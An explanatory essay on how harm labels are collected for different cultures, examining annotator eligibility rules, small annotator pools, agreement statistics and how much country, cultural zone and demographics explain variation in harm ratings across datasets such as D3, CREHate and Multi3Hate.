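# Who counts as a representative local annotator when harm is labeled for a culture

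## How a harm label is made, and what makes a harm local

A harm label is an annotator's recorded judgment of whether a text, an image or an AI model's output is harmful, or how harmful it is. Companies and researchers collect thousands of these labels and use them to build classifiers (programs that sort content into categories such as "hateful" and "not hateful") and to teach chat models which requests to refuse. Other things also shape what a model treats as harmful, but labels are one way developers deliberately build in a judgment about harm.

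People disagree about what is harmful, both between countries and within them. A developer who wants a model to behave acceptably in India or Kenya therefore has good reason to look for local annotators, and then has to decide who counts as local.

### From a post to a label

In one post from D3, a dataset of about 4,600 texts that Davani and colleagues published in 2024, the writer calls something disgusting and asks how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church will need "to wise up". Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) re-examined the votes on this post in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*.

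Labeling starts with choosing the items, and that choice largely determines how much annotators will disagree. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) excluded posts with a slur or an open call for harm, to keep only those that a person with experience of the targeted group would plausibly read differently from other people. Such a set is designed to produce disagreement, while annotators would hardly disagree about a set full of bomb-making questions.

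The next step is recruiting annotators, and the pools vary widely in size. Davani's team recruited some 4,300 annotators living in ten or more countries, enough for about 30 judgments per text, which is generous. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, hired 637 people through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, and had each of them judge about 50 AI-generated images along with the prompts (the typed requests) behind them. Other pools are tiny. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic language in several languages, used three people per language, nearly all of them students or staff at a university. Two linguistics undergraduates on an internship did the labeling for *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of the filters that remove harmful text from training data. Outsiders often cannot check who the annotators were. Saakyan and colleagues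 searched 1,062 candidate records and found eight datasets that reported both the demographics and the geographic origins of their annotators.

The annotators get instructions and judge the item, preferably alone. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a study of safety classifiers, they saw only the raw prompt, without the earlier label or one another's answers, and picked one of four grades from "Completely Safe" to "Completely Harmful". Working blind matters because annotators who were shown a language model's suggestions in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) moved their labels toward the model's. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement with GPT's labels rose by 0.32 on average. When a local annotator works from such suggestions, the labels partly reflect the model's view.

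Saakyan and colleagues grouped annotators by country and used the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, to place each country on two scales (traditional to secular, and survival to self-expression). None of the eight annotators from secular, self-expressive countries rated the Catholic Church post harmful, while all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did.

An aggregation rule then turns the annotators' judgments into one label. Under a majority rule, just those thirteen votes would make the label harmless, eight to five. A soft label, which keeps the share of annotators who chose each answer, would record the post as 38% harmful. If the pool had held five people from the first group and eight from the second, and nobody's opinion had changed, the majority label would have been harmful.

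Finally, developers use the labels to train or test models. To train a classifier, they give it labeled posts and adjust it until its predictions match the labels. To test one, they withhold the labels and count its mistakes. They use labels less directly for chat models, in a process that often starts with red-teaming.

### Local and universal harm

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output, for instance by typing requests that a malicious user might make. Developers use the results to find the model's weak spots and train it to respond better.

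For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) built the Aya red-teaming dataset by paying native speakers of eight languages to write such requests, around 900 in each language. The annotators also had to mark whether each request was harmful everywhere or only in specific cultures or languages. The paper defines a universal harm (mostly called "global" in the text) as one that people across the world recognize as harmful. A local harm takes some cultural or historical context to understand. It may target a particular group or arise from the vernacular or customs of one community.

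The annotator guidelines included three examples. A question in Spanish about how to build a bomb is universal. A question in Persian from a mother who wants her "little monkey" to grow up healthy is local, because "monkey" is an affectionate word for a baby in some languages but very offensive in Persian. A question in Punjabi about the best way to consume marijuana is also local, because many countries allow it. The dataset includes a Filipino prompt asking why the Badjao, an indigenous people left out of the Philippine education system, should not go to school.

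These are local for different reasons. The monkey example depends on a word, and the marijuana example on law and custom. Denying a people schooling would be ugly anywhere, so the Badjao prompt is local mostly because an annotator has to know who the Badjao are. An annotator can therefore get a local harm wrong through ignorance, without any difference in values. Something like this happened in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), where two doctoral researchers, both fluent in English, gave different labels partly because one of them did not know certain obscure harmful terms. With marijuana, however, two people can know all the relevant facts and still disagree.

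To call a harm local, an annotator also has to know about other places. The Persian speaker has to know that "monkey" is harmless elsewhere. That may be why annotators had so much trouble with the question. Aakanksha and colleagues warned them about "many submissions with incorrect responses" to it. The published guidelines also send annotators to Question 4 to record cultural sensitivity, but Question 4 is about alphabets, which probably added to the confusion. In the finished dataset, 34% of the 7,419 prompts are tagged local, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. These figures are rough because the person who wrote a prompt also tagged it, so the spread may reflect the writers as much as the cultures.

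To train a chat model, the researchers took 100 of these prompts per language, half of them local, and had a language model rephrase them into a much larger set. Two models answered each prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4 picked the better answer, and the researchers trained the chat model on those picks. Native speakers therefore decided what a dangerous question looked like but had no part in judging the replies.

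GPT-4 also did the testing, with native speakers checking a sample. Before safety training, the native speakers labeled 56.7% of the model's answers harmful and GPT-4 labeled 30.8% harmful. After the fullest version of the training, the figures were 30.5% and 14.4%. Aakanksha and colleagues took the overall agreement between GPT-4 and the humans, 67% to 82% depending on the model, as support for their method. That agreement does support the claim that training cut harm by about half, but the native speakers labeled roughly twice as many answers harmful as GPT-4 did, both before and after training.

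### Measuring agreement

The two students who labeled sentences for *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* agreed 85% of the time on whether to remove a text. Raw percentages overstate agreement, because annotators who both keep most texts will often match by chance. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance matches, was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The most general measure of this family is Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of annotators, for yes-or-no answers and for scales, and with gaps in the data. It compares the disagreement that annotators actually show with the disagreement that chance would produce:

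alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example in which Meg and Owen each mark ten items 0 or 1. They match on six, so observed disagreement is 0.40. Their twenty answers contain fourteen 0s and six 1s, and two of those answers drawn at random would differ about 44% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.44, or 0.095 using unrounded figures, which means their 60% agreement is barely better than chance.

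An alpha of 0 therefore means that annotators agree no more than shuffled answers would. At 0.3, they show 70% of the disagreement expected by chance, and at 0.8 they show 20%. Negative values suggest that annotators disagree systematically. Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024), in *K-Alpha Calculator*, repeat Krippendorff's rule of thumb: 0.8 and above is satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 supports tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor.

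That rule of thumb comes from content analysis, where researchers want different people to read a text the same way. Agreement on harm labels can fall far below it. Munir and colleagues got alphas of 0.07 and 0.11 in the two halves of their experiment, and they argue that such numbers reflect their choice of divisive posts rather than bad work. That seems right for their posts, but a low alpha alone cannot show whether annotators honestly disagreed or were careless.

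Alpha also ignores which annotator gave which label, a limitation that matters more for culture. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, count it as a strength that alpha treats annotators as "freely permutable". If ten annotators split five to five on a post, alpha is the same whether the split is between the capital and the north of the country or follows no pattern. Krippendorff also warns, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, that choosing close acquaintances as annotators, or letting annotators settle doubts by consensus, inflates alpha. Three friends from one university could reach 0.8 while their labels reveal almost nothing about what the rest of their country finds harmful.

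### The annotator's own view, or a fixed rule

How much annotators agree depends heavily on what the researchers ask them to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) separates two kinds of instruction. Under own-view instructions ("descriptive" in the paper), annotators say what they themselves think, which suits a researcher studying beliefs about hate speech. Under fixed-rule instructions ("prescriptive"), they apply a standard somebody else has written, which is what a social media company needs to enforce its content policy.

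They tried both on the same 200 Twitter posts, with 60 annotators split randomly into three groups of 20. The own-view group was asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and had a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement among many annotators) of 0.20. Another group got detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. The last group had to decide whether a post met "the criteria for hate speech", with only a short definition, and reached 0.15. So asking people to apply criteria does little to raise agreement unless the criteria are detailed. Without that detail, annotators seem to fall back on their own opinions.

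The identity of the annotator matters most under own-view instructions, because the annotator's opinion is the data. Recruiting different people changes the labels, even if no one makes a mistake. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative spread of beliefs takes dozens or hundreds of annotators per item, and they cite a study that collected judgments from 641 people on just 15 texts. Under a fixed rule, whoever wrote the rule has already made much of the decision, so it becomes more important to ask who wrote it. The annotators still matter, because no set of guidelines covers every case, and an annotator applying a rule against comparing people to animals will catch the Persian insult only if they know it is an insult.

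Wang and colleagues asked a question that doesn't fit neatly into either kind. They asked annotators how harmful *others* would find an image, as well as how harmful they found it themselves, and the ratings for others were consistently higher. Predicting other people's reactions depends more on knowing those people than on being one of them.

Belonging to a group may also affect ratings differently from drawing on that experience. Munir and colleagues asked 104 people in the United States and Canada to rate posts by their own views. Half were recruited for direct experience of the topic, such as migration, and they did not rate the posts as detectably more harmful than the other half did. But when the researchers had annotators talk through their own experiences before starting, average ratings rose from 2.78 to 3.12 on a five-point scale. With 52 people in each half, the study could easily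 have missed a modest effect of background. People who have just spent several minutes discussing their experiences may also guess that the researchers expect them to find harm. Munir and colleagues acknowledge this second concern but note that the ratings also spread further apart, which would not be expected if everyone were following the same hint.

"Representative" is therefore an ambiguous requirement for an annotator. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) trace the word through uses as different as a typical case, a miniature of a population and a person who stands for others. People who label harm for a culture can be representative in at least three senses. The pool of annotators can match the country's mix of people. An annotator can also belong to the group that the item attacks. Or an annotator can know about the harm and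 recognize the slur or the history behind it, whether or not they are its target.

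## The rules that decide who is local

Before an annotator can be representative in any of these senses, they have to meet the eligibility rule for the annotator pool. The rule might require a particular birthplace, language, number of years in the country or kind of family, and researchers usually put it in an appendix.

The most detailed rules come from datasets that test whether AI models know a culture's customs and norms, most of which don't contain harm labels. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) has 1,696 quiz questions about 45 countries and regions, such as what Singaporeans use to reserve a seat (a packet of tissues). *JuICE* (2026) contains cultural and linguistic mistakes that native speakers found or confirmed in chatbots' stories, ideas and advice. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (Tonga, Liu and colleagues, 2026), annotators judged a model's statements about daily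 life in five countries. In *VIDEONORMS* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025), annotators corrected a model's account of the social norms in American and Chinese television clips. *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI agents that shop and browse online notice taboos, such as giving a clock as a present in China, and asked annotators whether the taboos were real.

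| Source | Who counts as local | Annotators per country |
|---|---|---|
| Chiu and colleagues | Has the country's nationality and lived mainly there before age 18 | 5 |
| *JuICE* | Has spent at least half of their life in the country; speaks English and the main local language well | 10 to 14 |
| Tonga and colleagues | Native speaker of the local language with good English; ten years' residence; two native parents who live there; deep familiarity with the culture; finished high school | 2 |
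| Varimalla and colleagues | Born in the country and has always lived there; grew up with one language; identifies as monocultural | 3 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Native proficiency in the dominant language; deep understanding of the culture; a last name that fits the culture's common surnames | 3 |

Varimalla and colleagues published their screening questions and everyone's answers, without a pass mark, so their row describes the six people they chose.

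### Five Egyptians

Suppose all five teams are recruiting in Egypt, and the same five people apply to each. The applicants are all Egyptian citizens with university degrees and good English.

Marina, 30, belongs to the Coptic Christian minority, has an uncommon surname and has always lived in Egypt. Hamdi, 40, has also always lived there, but grew up speaking Nubian at home and learned Arabic at school. Salma, 25, has an Egyptian father and a Greek mother, but she has spent her whole life in Cairo and her parents spoke only Arabic to her. Karim, 33, left for Germany at 22 for a graduate degree, stayed eight years and came back three years ago. Nadia, 45, moved to Canada at 25, while her parents stayed in Egypt.

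| Applicant | Chiu and colleagues | *JuICE* | Tonga and colleagues | Varimalla and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marina (religious minority, uncommon surname) | Yes | Yes | Yes | If she calls herself monocultural | Probably not |
| Hamdi (minority language) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Salma (one foreign parent) | Yes | Yes | No | If she calls herself monocultural | Yes |
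| Karim (back after eight years abroad) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nadia (abroad for twenty years) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Nadia, who has lived in Canada for twenty years, passes four of the five rules, while Hamdi, who has never left Egypt, can be sure of passing only two.

Some of these results depend on accidents of circumstance. Nadia has spent 25 of her 45 years in Egypt, so she meets the half-a-life rule until she turns fifty. If she had left at 20, she would have stopped being local at forty. She meets the rule about parents because hers stayed in Egypt, and she would fail it if they moved to Toronto to be near her. Karim's ten years of residence count because the rule doesn't require them to be recent. Salma fails the same rule because her mother is Greek, regardless of what Salma knows about Egypt. If her father had been the Greek parent instead, his surname would probably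 have kept her out of the study of web agents as well.

Hamdi's case is odder because Tonga and colleagues list Egypt's native language as Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that Egyptians learn at school. Taken literally, their rule excludes all Egyptians. They presumably meant Arabic in general, in which case the rule excludes Hamdi.

The surname check is the hardest of these rules to defend. Qiu and colleagues describe Egypt's Coptic and Nubian communities and Ethiopia's more than 80 ethnic groups in their appendix, but they compare applicants' last names with the common ones. In some of their 17 countries, it's unclear what they would compare, because many Indonesians have only one name and Ethiopians usually take their father's first name as their second.

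### What strict rules are for

Qiu and colleagues added the surname check to reduce "false positives", meaning people who claim a culture that isn't theirs. Online recruitment attracts such people, and a researcher in California can't easily tell a real Egyptian from a fake one. But rejecting someone who does belong to the culture also does harm, and that mistake is much harder to notice. An impostor may give strange answers that somebody eventually spots, but nothing in the finished dataset would show that Marina had been turned away.

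The mistakes also affect some groups more than others. Most members of a majority already have a common surname, the dominant language as a mother tongue and two native parents, so nearly all of the people these requirements exclude are minorities, migrants and the children of migrants. Each added requirement makes the pool less representative of the country, even though it makes the pool look more authentic.

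Losing Marina may not matter much for questions about wedding presents, but it can matter for harm labels because she may be the person a post attacks. Three Muslim annotators can easily agree that a joke about Copts is harmless.

There is still a case for strict rules. Someone comparing American manners with Chinese ones has a reason to prefer people shaped by only one of the two cultures, and Nadia's idea of what offends Egyptians may be twenty years out of date. If those are the reasons for strict rules, the rules should produce annotators who see things in much the same way.

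*VIDEONORMS* has the strictest rule of all, but its screening didn't produce a single view in either country. The three American annotators gave matching answers on 54.0% of items and the three Chinese annotators on only 14.2%. On 40.8% of the Chinese items, all three differed. The 14.2% exaggerates how far apart the Chinese annotators were, because much of the disagreement probably comes from the task. Annotators started from a model's draft, and the Chinese drafts were so poor that annotators changed between 42% and 53% of the fields, depending on the show, against 18% to 26% for the American ones. People who rewrite that much will seldom end up with the same text. When they did agree on which norm was at stake, the Chinese annotators agreed about as well as the Americans on whether the characters had followed it (Fleiss' kappas of 0.59 to 0.73, against 0.59 to 0.76).

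Qiu and colleagues report excellent agreement among annotators (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86). But before annotation began, they had removed norms on which people within a country disagree significantly, and this filtering accounts for part of the agreement.

A childhood-residence rule doesn't guarantee a shared view either. Saha, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Reading between the Lines*, asked people on Prolific where they had spent most of their time before age 18, then had 8 people from India, 22 from Mexico and 20 from the United States mark whatever they found hard to understand in English book reviews. Agreement (alpha) on which reviews contained culturally difficult passages was 0.34 among the Mexicans and 0.26 among the Indians. The Americans agreed more with the Indians and Mexicans than with one another. The study measured comprehension, and agreement about harm may differ. But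 an early trial is relevant to asking one person to speak for a culture. The researchers asked six colleagues to mark what they did not understand given their cultural background, and the colleagues found it difficult to generalize about their own culture. The researchers dropped that question and simply asked people what they found hard.

Minorities can also be excluded after recruitment, when researchers discard items that annotators disagree on. Chiu and colleagues kept a question only if at least four of five annotators agreed on an answer, which cut more than 3,000 questions to 1,696. They noticed that some of the rejected questions were valid but concerned smaller groups. People in England, for instance, may not know a Welsh custom. They sent such questions to a second set of annotators, such as people living in Wales, and restored some of them. They could do this only for the United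 Kingdom and the United States, because Prolific didn't let them select people more narrowly in most other countries, so they could not have rechecked a question about a Nubian custom this way.

Similarly, in *JuICE*, a mistake that one annotator found stayed in the dataset only if the other agreed. The second annotator agreed in 64% of cases for American English and 87% for Bengali. Some of the rejected finds were surely wrong, but others may have been mistakes that only one of the two was in a position to notice. One mistake they agreed on was an Indonesian phrase that equated "religious activities" with Islamic study, though Indonesia officially recognizes six religions. If both annotators had shared the chatbot's assumption, neither would have noticed the mistake.

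### Two or three people per country

Even a rule that let everybody in wouldn't help much with pools this small. If a minority makes up a tenth of a country, researchers who picked three people at random would get nobody from that minority 73% of the time, and if they picked two, 81% of the time. They would need to pick 29 people to be 95% sure of including at least one member. Chiu and colleagues found fewer than 30 active annotators from Bangladesh on all of Prolific, and managed to recruit five.

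Nobody picks at random, either. Qiu and colleagues took the first three people in each country who qualified. Tonga and colleagues required only a high-school diploma, yet all ten of their annotators had degrees, and three of the ten had a doctorate or a postdoctoral qualification. The six annotators for *VIDEONORMS* were all graduates between 25 and 29. *JuICE* has larger pools, drawn mostly from universities and Prolific, but 13 of its 14 Bangladeshis were men, while 9 of its 10 South Koreans were women and 8 were under 25. A lopsided pool like that meets the half-a-life rule perfectly. (University recruitment comes up again with the African datasets.)

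Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, show how convenience can shape a pool of annotators. They studied which style of reply suits a conversation in each of eight countries, chosen partly because Prolific has many users there. Of their 24 annotators, eight were volunteers at the researchers' own American university, including two of the three Chinese and two of the three Koreans. For each country, they used three people's choices to calculate a range of acceptable styles, extending 0.674 standard deviations either side of the average, which would cover the middle half of opinions if those were normally distributed. Three answers are very few for estimating how much opinion varies within a country, and the researchers call for a larger study.

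Harm labeling also uses pools of this size. *DiaSafety-CC* (Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar, 2025) had three annotators from Nigeria and three from India relabel English dialogues that Western annotators had already labeled for safety. Only 32.6% of the dialogues got the same label from all six people and the original dataset. But with three annotators per country, it's hard to tell whether the disagreement reflects a Nigerian view or the views of three particular Nigerians. It helps that the annotators also gave reasons, from which Ajayi and colleagues concluded that annotators in both countries reacted more to dialogues aimed at groups than to those aimed at individuals.

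### Harm datasets record little about who was local

Most of the harm datasets that offer any evidence about culture have larger annotator pools than the culture quizzes but report less about the people in them. Of the eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues found, six average between 18 and 742 annotators per item. But only two of the eight, the image datasets DIVE and CulturalFrames, report annotators' country of birth, country of residence and nationality together. D3, DICES-990 (chatbot conversations) and Severity (a study of how bad people in eight countries consider different kinds of harmful content) report only where annotators live. CREHate, a set of posts labeled for toxicity, reports only nationality.

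The researchers may have recruited by different rules, but these facts are the only test of who was local that later users of the data have, and each one gives a different result for the five Egyptians. Residence admits everyone except Nadia, and it also admits an American who moved to Cairo last month. Nationality admits all five but excludes a Sudanese refugee who has lived in Cairo since she was four. Aakanksha and colleagues, whose red-teaming prompts supplied the examples of local harm, recruited by native language. That would admit Nadia and perhaps not Hamdi, and it doesn't identify a country, since a native speaker of Arabic could also come from Morocco or Iraq.

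Another weakness of nationality is that some people hold more than one. Saakyan and colleagues, citing earlier work on crowd platforms, warn that annotators may report whichever one pays the most. A dual citizen who does this has answered truthfully, but the dataset then records their judgments under a country they may barely know. For this reason the researchers trust birthplace over nationality. They also prefer birthplace or longest residence to current residence, because a recent immigrant may not have had time to absorb the local culture. The comparison of diaspora and in-country annotators addresses how well these criteria predict people's actual judgments.

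Havaldar and colleagues asked Prolific annotators to describe their cultural background and name the culture they knew best, then checked that the answer matched the nationality in Prolific's records. This should catch a dual citizen who grew up elsewhere and answers honestly. It could also wrongly exclude Hamdi if he writes "Nubian" and the person checking expects "Egyptian".

None of the eight harm datasets records how annotators describe their own culture. D3 and CulturalFrames don't report ethnicity, so readers can't tell whether a country's annotators included ethnic minorities. Some of the others use categories as broad as "Asian", which doesn't distinguish between groups within India. Recording annotators' backgrounds in more detail also doesn't make them representative. NLPositionality, a hate-speech dataset, reports both current and longest residence, but 97% of its annotators come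 from a single group of countries with similar values.

### Why nobody asks

Wang (2023), in *A hunt for the Snark*, summarizes a study with Shivani Kapania and Alex Taylor, in which they surveyed 44 machine-learning practitioners and interviewed 16. Most of those surveyed recognized that annotator diversity affects the quality of a dataset, but few used it when recruiting. They chose annotators by language or location and rarely considered their life experience or knowledge. Many had little idea who was labeling their data, because an outside platform had done the hiring and legal and privacy rules limited what they could ask. Those who did try for a diverse pool struggled to decide which social categories were relevant and to justify the expense.

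That study predates the current generation of models, and practice inside companies may have changed, but published research suggests the obstacles remain. In 2024, Chiu and colleagues could select annotators no more finely than by country in most places. In 2025, Havaldar and colleagues attributed their three-person pools to the limited supply of people on Prolific. In 2026, Saakyan and colleagues found no harm dataset with an annotator pool balanced by both culture and demographics (ethnicity, age and gender).

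Researchers could easily improve on these rules by asking most of the same questions without using the answers to turn people away. If a dataset records that Hamdi's first language is Nubian and that Nadia lives in Canada, later users can include or exclude their labels and see how much the results change. Researchers can also deal with ignorance directly. Chiu and colleagues let annotators answer that they did not know, and Tonga and colleagues hid five items with known answers in each batch and required four correct answers. The hidden items were meant to catch carelessness, but a similar test could check what applicants know about a country without asking who their parents are. The test would need questions from more than one community, or it would again favor the majority's view.

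Recording more about annotators carries a risk for them. Marina may have good reasons not to tell a foreign company her religion, and a leaked list of who belongs to which minority could do more damage than a bad label. Questions about religion and ethnicity therefore have to be optional, so even a careful dataset will have gaps, quite possibly among the people whose absence matters most.

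## How much an annotator's background explains

All these eligibility rules assume that background predicts judgment. Hamdi's mother tongue and Nadia's address matter for a harm label only if people like them tend to label posts differently from other Egyptians. Several large studies have found that country and the usual demographic categories (age, gender and ethnicity) do predict labels, but weakly, at least when researchers average over many items.

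### Separating the annotator from the item

Raw averages can mislead. If Egyptians give higher ratings than Canadians, they may have seen worse posts, or the Egyptian pool may contain a few very strict people. Saakyan and colleagues therefore used a multilevel model, a regression that estimates several sources of variation at once:

rating = baseline + group effects + annotator effect + item effect + error

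The baseline is the average rating in a reference group. A group effect is a fixed amount that the model adds for everyone who shares a characteristic, such as being a woman or coming from a certain cultural zone. A cultural zone is a set of countries with similar values and history, such as Latin America or Protestant Europe. The annotator effect is how much stricter or more lenient one person is than others in the same groups, across everything they rated. The item effect is how much worse an item looks to everybody than the average item does. The error is whatever remains, including slips and one person's reaction to a specific item.

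In D3, ratings run from 0 (not offensive at all) to 4. The baseline, for annotators in English-speaking countries, is 0.89, and the African-Islamic zone, which includes Egypt, adds 0.30. Suppose Marina, the Coptic applicant, is half a point stricter than others in her zone, and a post is 0.8 points more offensive than average. The model predicts a rating of 0.89 + 0.30 + 0.50 + 0.80, or 2.49. If she rates the post 3, the error is 0.51. For yes-or-no labels, the sum gives the log-odds of a "harmful" answer instead of a rating.

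The model treats annotator effects as draws from a bell curve centered on zero and estimates the curve's variance (the average squared distance from zero). If zone explains why some annotators are stricter than others, adding zone to the model shrinks the leftover annotator effects, and the drop in variance shows how much zone explains.

Adding a variable nearly always improves a model's fit a little, even if the variable is useless. Saakyan and colleagues used two checks for this. The likelihood ratio test compares how probable the observed ratings are with and without the new variable, and asks how often a useless variable would produce a gain that large. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) charges a fee for each extra quantity the model has to estimate:

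AIC = 2 × (number of estimated quantities) − 2 × (log-likelihood)

A lower AIC is better. AIC falls by twice any gain in log-likelihood, which is higher when the model makes the observed ratings more probable, and rises by 2 for each quantity added to the model. In CREHate, adding zone raised the log-likelihood from −19,518.18 to −19,517.37. This lowered AIC by 1.62, but the extra quantity added 2, so AIC got slightly worse. Adding age, gender and ethnicity improved AIC clearly, because the better fit lowered it by 33.6 while the extra quantities raised it by only 18.

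Neither check measures the size of an effect. D3 has so many ratings that it can reveal very small ones.

### Eight datasets

The table shows how much each addition reduced the variance between annotators. "n.s." marks additions that failed the likelihood ratio test. PRISM, the only new dataset here, consists of people's ratings of their own chatbot conversations.

| Dataset | Demographics | Cultural zone | Zone, after demographics |
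|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | 4.4% (n.s.) | 18.4% | 18.5% |
| DICES-990 | 7.4% | 7.6% | 6.5% |
| D3 | 0.8% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| Severity | 1.6% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| DIVE | 8.9% | 2.6% | none (n.s.) |
| NLPositionality | 10.5% (n.s.) | 1.7% (n.s.) | 2.1% (n.s.) |
| PRISM | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| CREHate | 5.6% | 0.4% (n.s.) | 1.1% |

Demographics and zone each reduced the variance in strictness by about 5% on average, and adding zone to a model that already included demographics improved it in six of the eight datasets. So culture matters beyond age, gender and ethnicity, but about 95% of the variation in strictness is between people who share a zone.

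The 5% average for zone may be too high, since it falls to 3.2% without CulturalFrames. In that dataset, annotators from each culture rated their own set of images, so it's hard to tell whether some annotators were stricter or their images were more objectionable. In DIVE, zone explained nothing once the model included ethnicity, age and gender. All of DIVE's annotators live in the United States or Britain, and their ethnicity probably carries much of the same information as their country of birth.

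Differences in strictness also account for only part of the variation. In D3, the variance between annotators is 0.43, the variance between items and topics combined is also 0.43, and the error variance is 1.11. Adding zone lowers the annotator variance to 0.41, a reduction equal to about 1% of the total variance.

The demographic figures, by contrast, may be too low, because records of ethnicity are patchy and opposite effects in different places can cancel out. In D3's English-speaking countries, women rated comments 0.26 points higher than men did, but they rated them 0.05 lower in the African-Islamic zone and 0.28 lower in the Confucian zone. Averaged over all zones, the gap is only 0.03. A developer who recruited more women, believing that women notice more harm, would be right in the English-speaking countries and wrong in the other two zones. Saakyan and colleagues found clear evidence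 of such regional differences in demographic effects only in D3, perhaps because it has the most ratings and is the only dataset with age and gender balanced within each zone.

### Countries against random groups

A more intuitive test compares majority votes. For *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) translated the captions of 300 internet memes so that each meme existed in English, German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. At least five people each from the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China then labeled the version in their own language as hate speech or not. Annotators had to be native speakers and nationals who had spent most of their lives in the country, still lived there and considered themselves monocultural. The researchers dropped the residence requirement for India and China when they ran out of eligible people.

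On average, the majority labels of two countries matched on 74% of memes. The United States and Germany agreed most (78%), and the United States and India least (67%).

Any two panels of five annotators will disagree sometimes, so culture doesn't explain all of the disagreement on 26% of memes. To measure how often this happens, Bui and colleagues drew two random groups of five from all the annotators of each meme, ignoring nationality, and compared the groups' majority labels. Over 30,000 repetitions, the random groups disagreed on 21% of memes, so grouping annotators by country added only about five percentage points.

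The 79% figure comes from random groups that mix all five countries, so it doesn't show how often two panels from the same country would agree. A meme that divides Indians from Americans can also divide two mixed panels if one happens to contain more Indians. Two panels of Germans would probably agree more often, in which case five points understates the effect of country. The researchers couldn't test this because they had only about five annotators per meme in each country.

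Their figures do allow a rough estimate for individuals. Krippendorff's alpha within countries ranged from 0.39 in Mexico to 0.47 in the United States, and "hate" and "not hate" were both common answers in every country. Two people from the same country must therefore have disagreed on between 26% and 30% of the memes. Replacing one Mexican annotator with another would change about as many labels as replacing one country's majority vote with another's. The comparison is a little unfair because majority votes smooth out individual quirks, but many projects have only two or three annotators per country, so those quirks still affect their labels.

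Lee, Jung and colleagues had already used this method to build CREHate in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023). They took 980 posts from an older, mostly American dataset and added 600 from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa, which they found by searching for hateful words supplied by local people. Five annotators from each of those countries and five from the United States labeled every post, and the majority vote became the country's label. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% of posts, while random groups of annotators agreed on 81%.

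Agreement varied widely between pairs of countries. Annotators from Australia and Britain agreed on 83.7% of posts, more than random groups did, while those from Singapore and South Africa agreed on 74.0%. For labeling hate speech in English, Australians and Britons are nearly a single pool. Singapore's labels differed most from the rest, but Singapore was also the only country where Lee and colleagues recruited through a platform called Tictag, which may account for some of the difference.

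Singapore and South Africa also help explain why zone reduced the variance so little for CREHate in the table. The two countries share a zone on the map that Saakyan and colleagues used. When the researchers instead divided countries into four quadrants by their scores on the two value scales, which separates Singapore from South Africa, the reduction in variance rose from 0.4% to 2.3% and passed the test. How much "culture" explains therefore depends partly on how researchers group people. Lee and colleagues also suggest comparing groups within a country, such as Chinese, Malay and Indian Singaporeans.

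### Moral concerns in 21 countries

Country and demographics leave much unexplained, and people's moral outlook is an obvious candidate for the rest. Davani, Díaz and colleagues tested this in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* with D3's 4,309 annotators, who came from 21 countries in eight regions. Each annotator rated 40 social media comments in English, and at least three people from every region rated each comment. Half of the annotators received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the other half used their own understanding. Everyone then answered a 36-statement questionnaire measuring six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity.

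Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and the East Asian region, which included Vietnam (both 0.80). These regional differences persisted when the researchers controlled separately for age, gender and socioeconomic status. The definition narrowed them only a little.

Some of the regional difference may come from comprehension. In *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz et al., 2024), people in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they did not understand about 6% of the comments, compared with 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa. People in mostly English-speaking regions probably don't understand English comments less well. They may be quicker to notice that they have missed a reference, or people elsewhere may have rated comments they only half understood.

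Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, country for 2.9% and region for 0.7%. The share for individuals is lower, about 22%, when calculated from the variances that Saakyan and colleagues report for the same dataset. The two teams used different models, but in both, ratings vary far more between individuals than between countries or regions.

Two of the moral concerns, Care (avoiding physical or emotional damage to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination), helped explain the gaps between regions. People in different regions scored differently on both, and in most regions people with higher scores found comments more offensive. The East Asian region showed the opposite pattern, which Davani and colleagues attribute to unusual data from China, where annotators gave very low ratings and two-thirds of them were between 30 and 50.

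The researchers then split each person's Care score into their country's average and their distance from that average. People one point above their country's average rated comments 0.14 points higher. People in countries with an average one point higher rated comments 0.27 points higher, but with only 21 countries this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero (p = 0.087). Davani and colleagues conclude that individuals' moral values matter more than their countries' norms.

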